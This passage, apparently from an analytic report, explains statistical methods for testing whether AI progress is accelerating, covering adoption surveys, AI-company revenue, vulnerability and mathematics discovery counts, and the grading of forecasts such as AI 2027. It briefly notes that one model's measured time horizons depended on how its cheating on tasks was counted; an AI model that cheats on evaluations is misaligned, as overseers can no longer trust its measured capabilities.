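With staggered access, Anthropic would give each new internal model to randomly chosen teams first and to the others a few weeks later. Comparing the two groups before and after the first group gets the model would remove the effect of anything that affects both equally, such as a new cluster of chips. However, this would measure only the gain from the newest model over the previous one. To estimate the full effect of AI, Anthropic would have to add up the gains over many releases or have some teams work without AI.

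Such an experiment would have few teams. If each group had ten teams and the logarithm of a team's output had a standard deviation of 0.5, the true uplift would have to be about 1.9 for a single comparison of the groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If output before and after had a correlation of 0.8 across teams, measuring the change within each team would lower the required uplift to about 1.5, which may still be more than one new model adds.

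Teams also share code and ideas. If the first group uses the new model to build a better training tool, the second group benefits too, and the measured difference understates the new model's effect. The AECI can't be the outcome measure, because all the teams contribute to the same model. The experiment would need a separate measure for each team, such as improvements in training efficiency that pass a fixed test, and those can take months to appear.

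The company would also have to accept slower work in some teams while its rivals went ahead, and researchers might refuse or quietly use AI anyway. For its own trials, METR considered assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on all their tasks, so that nobody could withhold particular tasks. It expected that even more people would decline to take part and that the estimates would be less precise. Short, well-paid experiments might get better compliance. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would prevent people from choosing their own, but the tasks would be less like real work.

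Restrictions on AI use that are imposed for reasons other than measurement could provide some evidence with little extra effort. The 14-day wait that Amodei announced in November delays the use of new models in research, but it applies to the whole company at once, so there is no comparison group. If Anthropic ended the wait on a randomly chosen day for each team, the teams still waiting could be compared with those that already had access.

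## Testing for acceleration in use, revenue and discoveries

Benchmarks measure what models can do under test conditions. Analysts can also look for acceleration in how many people use AI, how much they pay for it and what they discover with its help. The same tests for a change of slope apply, but the data need different preparation because a share cannot exceed 100%, a total can accelerate even when none of its parts does, and a count of discoveries depends on how hard people look for them.

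### Why shares need log-odds

A new technology often spreads through contact between people who use it and people who don't yet. If p is the share of users and r is a constant, then

dp/dt = r · p(1 − p).

The share p follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50%, while its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by r every year. A straight line in log-odds therefore means the technology is spreading at a constant pace. Measured in percentage points, the same spread speeds up and then slows down, as test scores do. A rise from 5% to 10% adds 0.75 to the log-odds, but a rise from 45% to 50% adds only 0.20.

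The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives Google's figures for the AI-written share of its new code as 25% in October 2024, 50% by fall 2025 and 75% in April 2026. The log-odds are −1.10, 0 and 1.10, so the two steps are equal, and each tripled the ratio of AI-written to human-written code. The first step took about 12 months and the second about six, which gives a slope ratio of 2.

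The ratio is also 2 in percentage points, but only because 25% and 75% are equally far from 50%. If the figures on the same dates had been 5%, 30% and 55%, the ratio would still be 2 in percentage points but 1.0 in log-odds.

Three loosely dated points are weak evidence. If "fall" means September, the ratio is 1.6, and if it means November, the ratio is 2.6. Rounding matters about as much, since the ratio would be 2.5 if the true middle value were 47% and 1.6 if it were 53%. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so scatter can't be estimated either. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives an extra figure of about 30% for April 2025. With that figure included, growth was 0.5 log-odds a year for six months, 1.7 for the next six and 2.2 for the last six, so most of the speed-up would have come before fall 2025.

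Google also reports these figures itself, and outsiders cannot check them. The company counts code that AI generated and engineers approved. A line that AI drafts and an engineer rewrites could count either way, so a change in how Google classifies such lines would alter the trend. The share also doesn't measure the volume of code. The odds that a line is AI-written would triple if AI wrote three times as much code or if people wrote a third as much.

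By October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, no longer considered the share of code written by AI meaningful, because AI influences nearly every line the company ships. According to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question*, he pointed instead to Argon, a new Google system. In the four weeks after its launch, engineers submitted 30% more code changes and reversed about a third fewer changes. Four weeks is too short a period to distinguish a lasting change in the growth rate from a one-time jump.

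Log-odds exaggerate small errors in shares near 0% or 100%. In log-odds, a rise from 97% to 99% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 75%, so a small error in a very high share can look like rapid growth.

### AI use in the US Census survey

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. This is the best long series on AI use by American firms, but the question's wording has changed twice. Until the autumn of 2025, the question covered AI used "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the bureau broadened it to "any of its business functions".

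Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that measured use jumped from about 10% to about 18%. In log-odds, that equals more than a year of growth at the earlier pace. An analyst who joined the two series would mistake the jump for a surge in adoption.

No survey used both wordings, so there is no overlap for splicing the series. The U.S. Census Bureau also collected no data between 1 October and 13 November 2025, during a government shutdown, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. A single correction for all firms would not work because the jump ranged from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing, according to Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Even in log-odds, the jump was about twice as large in manufacturing as in professional services.

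It is still valid to measure growth within each wording, and to compare industries or firm sizes on the same date. The table uses Tabarrok's figure for September 2023 and Allen's for the year to September 2025, during which use rose by 3.9 points, or 68%. The last two rows are lines fitted to the bureau's two-week results, as reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Period | Question | Growth in points a year | Growth in log-odds a year |
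|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to September 2024 | Producing goods or services | 2.0 | 0.46 |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 3.9 | 0.56 |
| November 2025 to April 2026 | Any business function | 5.9 | 0.39 |
| May to October 2026 | Any business function | 11.2 | 0.65 |

Adoption seems to speed up at every stage when measured in percentage points, but in log-odds the slope ratio under the old wording is only 1.2. If each survey were a simple random sample of 20,000 firms, about the number that replied in late 2025, the difference between the two slopes would be 0.10 with a standard error of 0.08. These three values therefore do not establish that adoption was accelerating before the question changed.

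Under the broader wording, growth in the later surveys is 1.7 times growth in the earlier ones. The difference is 3.4 standard errors, which would usually be convincing. But the bureau draws a new sample of businesses every year, and growth was fastest in the last six of these 24 surveys, which went to a new sample. In the 18 surveys before them, growth was 0.29 a year in the first half and 0.48 in the second, a difference of only 1.5 standard errors. The evidence for a speed-up in 2026 therefore comes largely from one new sample, and more surveys of the same businesses could confirm the speed-up.

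The choice of ceiling matters less. Assuming that only half of all firms would ever use AI changes 1 − p to 0.5 − p and raises the ratio from 1.7 to about 1.8.

Comparing growth rates across the two wordings requires the further assumption that the broader question multiplied the odds of a "yes" by a constant factor. The uneven jumps across industries make this doubtful. If the assumption holds, growth averaged 0.50 log-odds a year from November 2025 to October 2026, slightly below the 0.56 in the last year of the old wording.

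Short dips have also misled readers of this survey. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of falling AI use among large companies. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) updated the chart a year later. Among firms with at least 250 employees, AI use under the broader wording had risen from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October.

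The wording changed a second time after an executive order renamed the technology. From 19 October 2026, the survey asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The share answering "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, then rose to 25.0% in the survey covering the two weeks to 1 November.

The slip may reflect more "do not know" answers rather than a fall in use. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that these answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% at the same time, although nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. An analyst should start a third series in October 2026 and report it with and without the "do not know" answers.

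Other sources put the level of AI use much higher because they count something else. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by number of employees. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which counts payments instead of survey answers, finds that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026.

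The growth rate also depends on the source. Allen reports that workers' use of generative AI rose by 9.7 percentage points in the year to November 2025, to about 41%. That rise was 2.5 times the rise among firms in percentage points, but it was smaller in log-odds (0.42, compared with 0.56 for firms).

### When a total speeds up and its parts do not

Revenue has no upper limit, so its logarithm is usually the right scale. However, analysts often add several companies together, which makes the test harder. Todd estimated in the spring of 2026 that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and by an annualised factor of 8 in the first months of 2026. These factors equal 1.7, 2.2 and 3.0 doublings a year, so the slope ratio from 2024 to 2026 is 1.8.

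Todd attributes the rise largely to the changing mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had grown 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

| Year | Company A, growing 3.5 times a year | Company B, growing 10 times a year | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 | – |
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 31 | 4.4 times |
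| 2 | 73.5 | 100 | 173.5 | 5.6 times |
| 3 | 257 | 1,000 | 1,257 | 7.2 times |

The total speeds up even though neither company does. The total's growth factor is the average of the two companies' factors, weighted by their revenue at the start of the year, and company B's weight rises from 14% to 58% over the first two years. If each company grows continuously at a constant rate, the total's growth rate increases each year by the revenue-weighted variance of the companies' growth rates. It stops increasing only when all the companies grow equally fast or one of them makes up nearly the whole total.

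Todd's rounded rates do not quite reproduce his totals. If OpenAI grew at least threefold in 2024 and the total grew 3.2 times, Anthropic had at most about 3% of the revenue at the start of that year. If each company's growth rate then stayed constant, the total would have grown at most 3.6 times in 2025, well short of Todd's 4.7. At least one company may have sped up. But if OpenAI grew at a constant 2.5 times a year, the total would grow 3.2, 4.7 and 7.2 times in successive years without either company accelerating, so a modest error in one growth rate could remove the discrepancy.

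The best remedy is to test each company's series separately. Todd's figures do contain one sign of acceleration within a company. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which is an annualised growth of 81 times. Annualising raises the quarterly factor to the fourth power, so a factor of 2.8 would have given 61 and 3.2 would have given 105. Todd doubted that Anthropic could sustain such growth, because there was not enough compute. He proposed watching whether the company kept to its trend of 10 times a year or slowed to OpenAI's rate once it had caught up.

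The revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic in this comparison are unaudited. Both were private companies. Annualised revenue scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year, which can exaggerate a temporary burst. Google publishes audited accounts, but Todd left out Gemini because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of the company's. He thinks Gemini's usage grew faster than OpenAI's but more slowly than Anthropic's.

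Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, so even accurate revenue figures reflect changes in price as well as use. If prices halve and use triples, revenue rises by only 50%. Revenue growth can therefore speed up just because prices stop falling.

### The ratio of two event rates

Discoveries come as counts. If x₁ events occurred over a time t₁ and x₂ over a later time t₂, the rate ratio and the standard error of its logarithm are

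R = (x₂/t₂) / (x₁/t₁) and SE(ln R) ≈ √(1/x₁ + 1/x₂).

This is the slope ratio of the running total, because the total grows at the event rate. The standard error assumes events occur independently, so each count's variance equals its mean.

In an August 2026 review for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries, taking January 2026 as a possible breakpoint. They found the clearest change in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. The table applies the formula to four of the series METR collected. cURL is a widely used program for transferring data, and OpenSSL is an encryption library.

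| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 | 4.0 to 17.3 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 | 4.6 to 25.8 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 | 2.3 to 3.3 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 | 2.4 to 2.7 |

For cURL, the nine events in 2025 contribute four times as much to the variance as the 36 in 2026, so counting for more months would hardly narrow the interval. A longer baseline would help more. The intervals are also too narrow if vulnerabilities arrive in batches, as Microsoft's do on its monthly update day. If the variance of the counts is four times their mean, the standard error doubles and cURL's interval widens to between 1.9 and 36, which still excludes 1.

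Chance therefore does not explain the rise, but more searching could. The number of vulnerabilities found is the number of searches multiplied by the finds per search. A ratio of 8 could mean that people searched eight times as often with the same tools, or equally often with tools that found eight times as many vulnerabilities per search. Cheap AI tools probably raise both. METR suggests that heavy spending may partly explain why this field sped up more than others, and notes that Anthropic alone announced up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

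Changes in reporting can also distort the counts. Projects might now record minor flaws they used to fix without announcing, but this cannot explain all of the increase in cURL, where the share of flaws rated low-severity fell from 7 of 9 (78%) in 2025 to 22 of 36 (61%) in 2026. Across METR's sources, the counts usually rose less in the more severe categories, but they still rose.

Credits to AI don't reliably show how much it contributed. METR could link only 15 of cURL's 36 vulnerabilities to AI, and for 14 of those the only link was that the credited finder worked for an AI security company. Without the 15, the discovery rate would still have risen 4.9-fold. People may have used AI without mentioning it, or its arrival may have led them to search harder by traditional means.

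The number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has grown much less than the number recorded. Vulncheck, a security company that METR quotes, counted 10% more exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while all recorded vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Exploitation can follow disclosure by months or years, so the number exploited could still rise later.

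### Mathematics and optimisation

METR's evidence for mathematics is weaker. Mathematicians resolved 13 of the 100 open problems on Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. Between the list's revision in December 2025 and mid-August, METR counted two more problems as solved and a third as half solved. Even if the third counts as fully solved, the ratio of the new rate to the old is 2.6, with an interval from 0.7 to 9.2, which is too wide to establish an acceleration.

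The much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős shows a sharp rise in solutions credited to AI in 2026. The list's maintainer warns against using his records to measure the pace of solutions, and METR had to infer when problems were solved from the publication years of the papers cited. The pace in the reconstructed series also increased in 2024, which METR cannot explain.

Optimisation is easier to measure because the goal is a number, such as the time a program takes. METR examined seven optimisation records and found no clear change of slope like those in the other two fields. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. AI has contributed to speed records for training small neural networks, but its contributions were not unusually large.

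METR finds this puzzling because researchers have announced many successful AI optimisations. AI companies may be keeping their best methods secret, in which case public records understate progress in the field that matters most for AI research. AI agents collected and analysed all of METR's data. METR's staff checked the results but expect that some mistakes remain.

Papers are easier to count than discoveries. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) examined about 20 years of records from arXiv, a public archive of research papers, and the full text of around 70,000 papers. The archive's AI category more than quadrupled in recent years, but much of that growth may be research about language models, not research that AI made faster. Brand found only weak evidence of acceleration elsewhere.

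The result also depended on how Brand counted output per author. Researchers who had posted papers before 2020 now put their names on more papers each year, but their output was flat when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors. The rise came from larger teams, so giving every author full credit would have made output per person appear to accelerate.

Papers also did not contain more theorems. Brand had AI models review 4,800 proofs, reasoning that fewer AI-detectable errors would remain if authors were using AI to check their work. The error rate was, if anything, higher in 2025 than before. Many authors evidently did not use the tools this way, so the flat results may reflect slow adoption as much as AI's limited ability.

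Brand published in June 2026, and some fields have changed quickly since the start of that year. METR reports that new papers in combinatorics roughly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July, compared with a monthly average of 368 in 2025. The value of these papers is unknown. Brand cites a similar case in software, where a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI greatly increased the amount of code but had a much smaller effect on the number of releases.

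### What a rise in use can reveal about capability

A technology that never improves can still spread along an S-shaped curve, so steady growth in the log-odds of use is not evidence that AI is getting better. An increase in that growth rate needs an explanation, but the cause could be lower prices, easier products or pressure from managers rather than better models. Slow growth in use is equally poor evidence that capability has stalled, because adoption and revenue can lag behind improvements in the models.

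AI can also be widely used without having much effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. A yes-or-no measure of adoption counts a firm with one occasional user the same as one that has reorganised its work around AI.

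An individual discovery can set a lower bound on what a person and a model can achieve together, but it does not measure the rate of progress. For example, METR lists a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known open problem, that a mathematician found with Claude Fable in 2026. To measure the rate, researchers could give each new model the same budget to search the same unpatched software for vulnerabilities. Holding the search effort fixed would separate the effect of better models from that of more searching, which the public counts cannot do.

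## Comparing forecasts with what happened

Analysts can compare the pace of progress with what informed people forecast, as well as with the pace in an earlier period. A forecast can be badly wrong even if the growth rate hasn't changed, so a forecast error doesn't by itself show that progress has accelerated.

### Setting up the comparison

Forecasters need to specify a measure, a data source and a date before anyone knows the outcome. "AI will complete ten-hour tasks by the end of 2026" leaves open whose tasks, at what success rate and how cheating is counted. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours depending on how cheating was counted, so a forecaster who chose the rule afterwards could have claimed very different results.

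The analyst should also use the version of the data that the forecaster had. Suppose someone who knew GPT-5's original horizon of 138 minutes forecast two doublings within a year, and a new model was exactly two doublings better. On METR's revised suite, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes, so the new model's would be 856. Going from the old 138 minutes to 856 is 2.6 doublings, so progress looks 30% faster than forecast only because the test changed. Taking both values from the same suite avoids this error.

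The record should include every forecast, because a list of only the best calls is far less informative. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. It counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. These grades are the report's own, which matters most for the partial hits.

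The timing of a review can also bias the record. A forecast for the end of 2026 may turn out to be too low as early as April, but nobody can confirm that it was too high until the deadline. A review before the deadline will therefore overstate the share of forecasts that were too low.

### Scoring a probability forecast

Two forecasts with the same median can deserve very different scores. In an invented example, both have a median time horizon of three hours, but one has an 80% range of 2.5 to 3.6 hours and the other has a range of 1.5 to 6. If both follow a normal distribution on the log scale, an outcome of five hours is at the 83rd percentile of the wide forecast, which is unremarkable, but beyond the 99.9th percentile of the narrow one.

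Over many forecasts, about half of the outcomes should fall below the median and about 80% should fall inside the 80% ranges. Checking this takes many separate questions, because forecasts that depend on the same view of AI progress will tend to be wrong together.

For an event that either happens or doesn't, two common scores are

Brier score = (p − x)² and log score = −ln(probability given to what happened),

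where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and neither score rewards a forecaster for stating a probability they don't believe. If an event happens, a forecast of 4% has a Brier score of 0.92 and a log score of 3.2, while a forecast of 20% scores 0.64 and 1.6. The log score punishes confident mistakes more heavily, and it is infinite for a forecaster who gave the outcome no chance at all.

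### The pace ratio

These scores measure how good a forecast was, but not how fast progress was relative to what it predicted. To measure that, analysts use the pace ratio, which is the progress observed since the forecast divided by the progress the forecast implied for the same period. A ratio of 1 means progress matched the forecast.

As with slope ratios, the pace ratio for a measure that grows exponentially should be calculated from logarithms. If a forecast implied tenfold growth in a year and the measure grew fivefold, the ratio of growth factors is 0.5, but the pace ratio is log 5 / log 10, or 0.70. The pace ratio can be used to estimate dates. At a constant growth rate, the measure would reach tenfold growth after 1/0.70 years, or about 17 months, whereas using 0.5 would wrongly give two years.

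Another version divides times instead of gains. The analyst divides the time the forecast would have taken to reach today's level by the time that has actually passed. The two versions agree if the forecast is a straight line, but not if it bends. Suppose an index was forecast to gain 10 points in the first year and 20 in the second, but gained only 20 over the two years. The ratio of gains is 20/30, or 0.67. The forecast would have reached 20 points after 18 months, so the ratio of times is 18/24, or 0.75.

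Both versions are unstable soon after a forecast, when the predicted gain is still small. A forecast of 14 points a year on the ECI implies a gain of only 1.2 points in the first month, so an error of two points in the measured gain changes the pace ratio by 1.7. After a year, the same error changes it by 0.14.

Averaging pace ratios brings further problems. The arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, although one measure went at half the forecast pace and the other at double. Their geometric mean is 1. Related measures also shouldn't each count as independent evidence. If seven ratios have pairwise correlations of 0.7, their average is about as precise as the average of 1.3 independent ratios.

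### How AI 2027 scored on its first year

The best-known use of pace ratios is grading *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It described month by month how AI might automate coding, then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They called 2027 their most likely year for AI at that level, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought it more likely than not that events would run behind the scenario.

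In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario by estimating a pace ratio for each numerical prediction. The combined ratio was about 65%, but most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

Individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a pace ratio of 0.19. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, about six months after the scenario was published, instead of in June, two months after publication, as predicted.

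The overall figure depended heavily on how the group averaged the predictions. Combining categories gave 58–66%, while averaging all 15 predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. The group preferred the category averages because it didn't want one topic to dominate, which is reasonable because those seven predictions are closely related.

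The time horizon has two pace ratios because the graph the group originally published contained an error. METR's 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the published line, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central line from the group's April 2025 model. The 0.66 should still be reported because the published line is the forecast readers saw, but the 1.04 is more useful for judging the model behind it.

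Uplift in AI software research was furthest behind, at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, according to Second Thoughts. The scenario came out before METR's first randomised trial, so the AI Futures Project has since lowered its estimate of uplift at the start. It now estimates that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally thought it was at the beginning of that year.

Mixing old and new estimates in this way can hide real progress. Suppose a forecaster believes that uplift is 1.2 and predicts that it will rise to 1.4. Later evidence puts the starting value at 1.0 and the final value at 1.2. Uplift then appears unchanged if it is measured from the old starting value, and the pace ratio is 0. If it is measured from the revised starting value, uplift rose by 0.2, as predicted, and the ratio is 1. A single ratio cannot show both that the forecaster misjudged the level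 and that they predicted the growth correctly.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected slower growth in computing power and staff, which shifted the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

### The revised grade and the moving forecasts

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the grade to roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged. AI would automate coding in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

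The higher grade does not establish that progress had sped up since the first grade, because the set of predictions had changed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the large miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Removing a single low score can raise the mean considerably. For example, the mean of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 is 0.66, but it rises to 0.78 without the 0.2. To show a change in pace, the graders would have to score the same measures in both periods.

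The predictions without numbers had also become less accurate. The section on early 2026 correctly emphasised coding, but the section on mid-2026 described China merging its AI projects, which had not happened.

The group's forecasts of future dates changed for similar reasons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One cause was faster growth in METR's horizon. Another was that he now thought automation would require an 80% horizon of one year instead of three. That difference is 1.6 doublings, or about six months at one doubling every four months, and does not reflect a faster trend.

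### The update after METR's report

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined that estimate with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, and concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast.

That put AI's effect on the pace five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Nineteen months had passed since publication, so the time-based pace ratio on this measure was 24/19, or about 1.3. The first grading had found uplift far behind the scenario. Much of the reversal may come from a change in the source of evidence, because the earlier grade relied on the group's own estimates, while this one relied on METR's judgement about a single company.

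The result was unlikely under the group's own model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's settings, had put the probability of a factor of at least 1.7 in November 2026 below 4%. Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi.

The update mainly concerns when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. That is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All six authors now think it will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

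| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
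| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The dates from the six methods are not fully independent. Most rely on data about Anthropic from METR, the company's ratings or its staff surveys, so an error in that data would shift several dates at once.

The filtering in the last row also treats the factor of 1.7 as precisely measured, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up would put AI's own factor anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4. If the prior probability of a fast pace is 4%, evidence would have to be 24 times as likely under a fast pace as under a slow one to raise that probability to 50%. Evidence five times as likely would raise it only to 17%. However, an outcome this improbable under the model is also a reason to doubt the model. The authors looked for faults in it but reached no strong conclusions.

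The forecast also depends on whether the speed-up keeps growing. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, reports that 2027 would bring as much progress as about two years did at the earlier pace if the current pace held, but as much as four to five years did in the group's model, where each gain speeds up the next. That assumption therefore accounts for half or more of the progress the model predicts for 2027.

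Readers drew different conclusions from the same evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### A panel that expected slower progress

Many other forecasters erred in the opposite direction from AI 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP that includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts with the results up to October 2026.

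Most panellists expected METR's best 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but a model reached three hours in April. If they made this forecast in August 2025, when Todd joined the panel, the progress they expected in 16 months took eight, a time-based pace ratio of 2. Todd's forecast of six hours by the end of the year could still be right.

On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, Todd forecast a best score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of any group on the panel. The best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, he forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the score reached 94% by September 2026. That was more than three years earlier than he forecast, so the pace ratio since August 2025 is nearly 4.

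Revenue also exceeded forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the total had passed $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027 projected only $38 billion for its leading company in September, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion.

This is strong evidence that these forecasts were too low, but it covers only a few questions, and Todd graded his own forecasts. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within his stated ranges and two were far too low. The review came two months before the end-of-year deadlines, and Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may be too high.

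Forecasts for 2025 had more mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey by the AI Digest. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

### Do forecast horizons match real work?

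A forecast can also be right about a benchmark without being right about what people care about. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (Ramez Naam, November 2026) argues that the well-known charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting OpenAI's data for flawed tasks and tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, and those in the original AI 2027 scenario are more than 100 times as long.

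The compared quantities differ somewhat, both in their unit of time and in the kind of task they cover. METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled person who is new to it. An expert who works in that area every day may be up to ten times as fast, as Naam acknowledges. If so, a 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two to three times shorter than on METR's suite. For software tasks whose results take little effort to check, it finds horizons about 20 times longer than METR's. A single model's horizons can therefore differ by a factor of 40 or more, depending on the work.

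The success rate matters just as much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the agents' estimated success rates on research tasks of two lengths.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the two October values gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives 51 and 13 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore doubled about every five months, close to the pace of METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon grew at a rate that would double it in about 19 months.

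This is a rough calculation from two points, and the 80% horizons are well outside the range those points cover. But it suggests that much of the slow growth Naam describes is specific to high reliability. Agents improved quickly on tasks of several hours but still often failed at short ones. If METR's horizon doubled every four months over the same period, the gap widened by a factor of only 1.3 at 50% success, compared with 2.6 at 80%.

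The tasks may also have changed over the period. OpenAI cautions that researchers might have changed what they delegated as the models improved, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. With equal numbers of each, the average success rate would be 52%. If monitoring rose to 70% of the tasks, the average would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agents. Giving agents harder work would lower the average and hide progress.

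Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that an agent with a 30-hour horizon can't necessarily be trusted with a week of research. It does not show that the forecasters were wrong about METR's measure, because AI 2027 used METR's definition of task length and warned that real work might differ. A constant gap between METR's measure and real work would also leave the growth rate unchanged. Naam's stronger argument is that the gap is growing. He finds that it is growing rapidly at 80% success, whereas Redwood Research sees no sign of this. Recording how each new model performs on the same set of internal tasks would help settle the disagreement.

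### Why a missed forecast is not evidence of acceleration

The pace ratio and the slope ratio have the same numerator but different denominators. If growth is constant within each period, b₁ is the baseline growth rate, b₂ the later one and f the rate that the forecaster expected, then

slope ratio = b₂/b₁ = pace ratio × f/b₁.

The two ratios are equal only if the forecaster extended the baseline trend. The invented cases below give growth rates in doublings a year.

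| Forecaster | Baseline | Forecast | Observed | Pace ratio | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a slowdown | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Extends the trend | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Expects a large acceleration | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

In the first case, progress is twice as fast as forecast but has not accelerated. In the last case, progress is well below the forecast even though it has accelerated by 50%.

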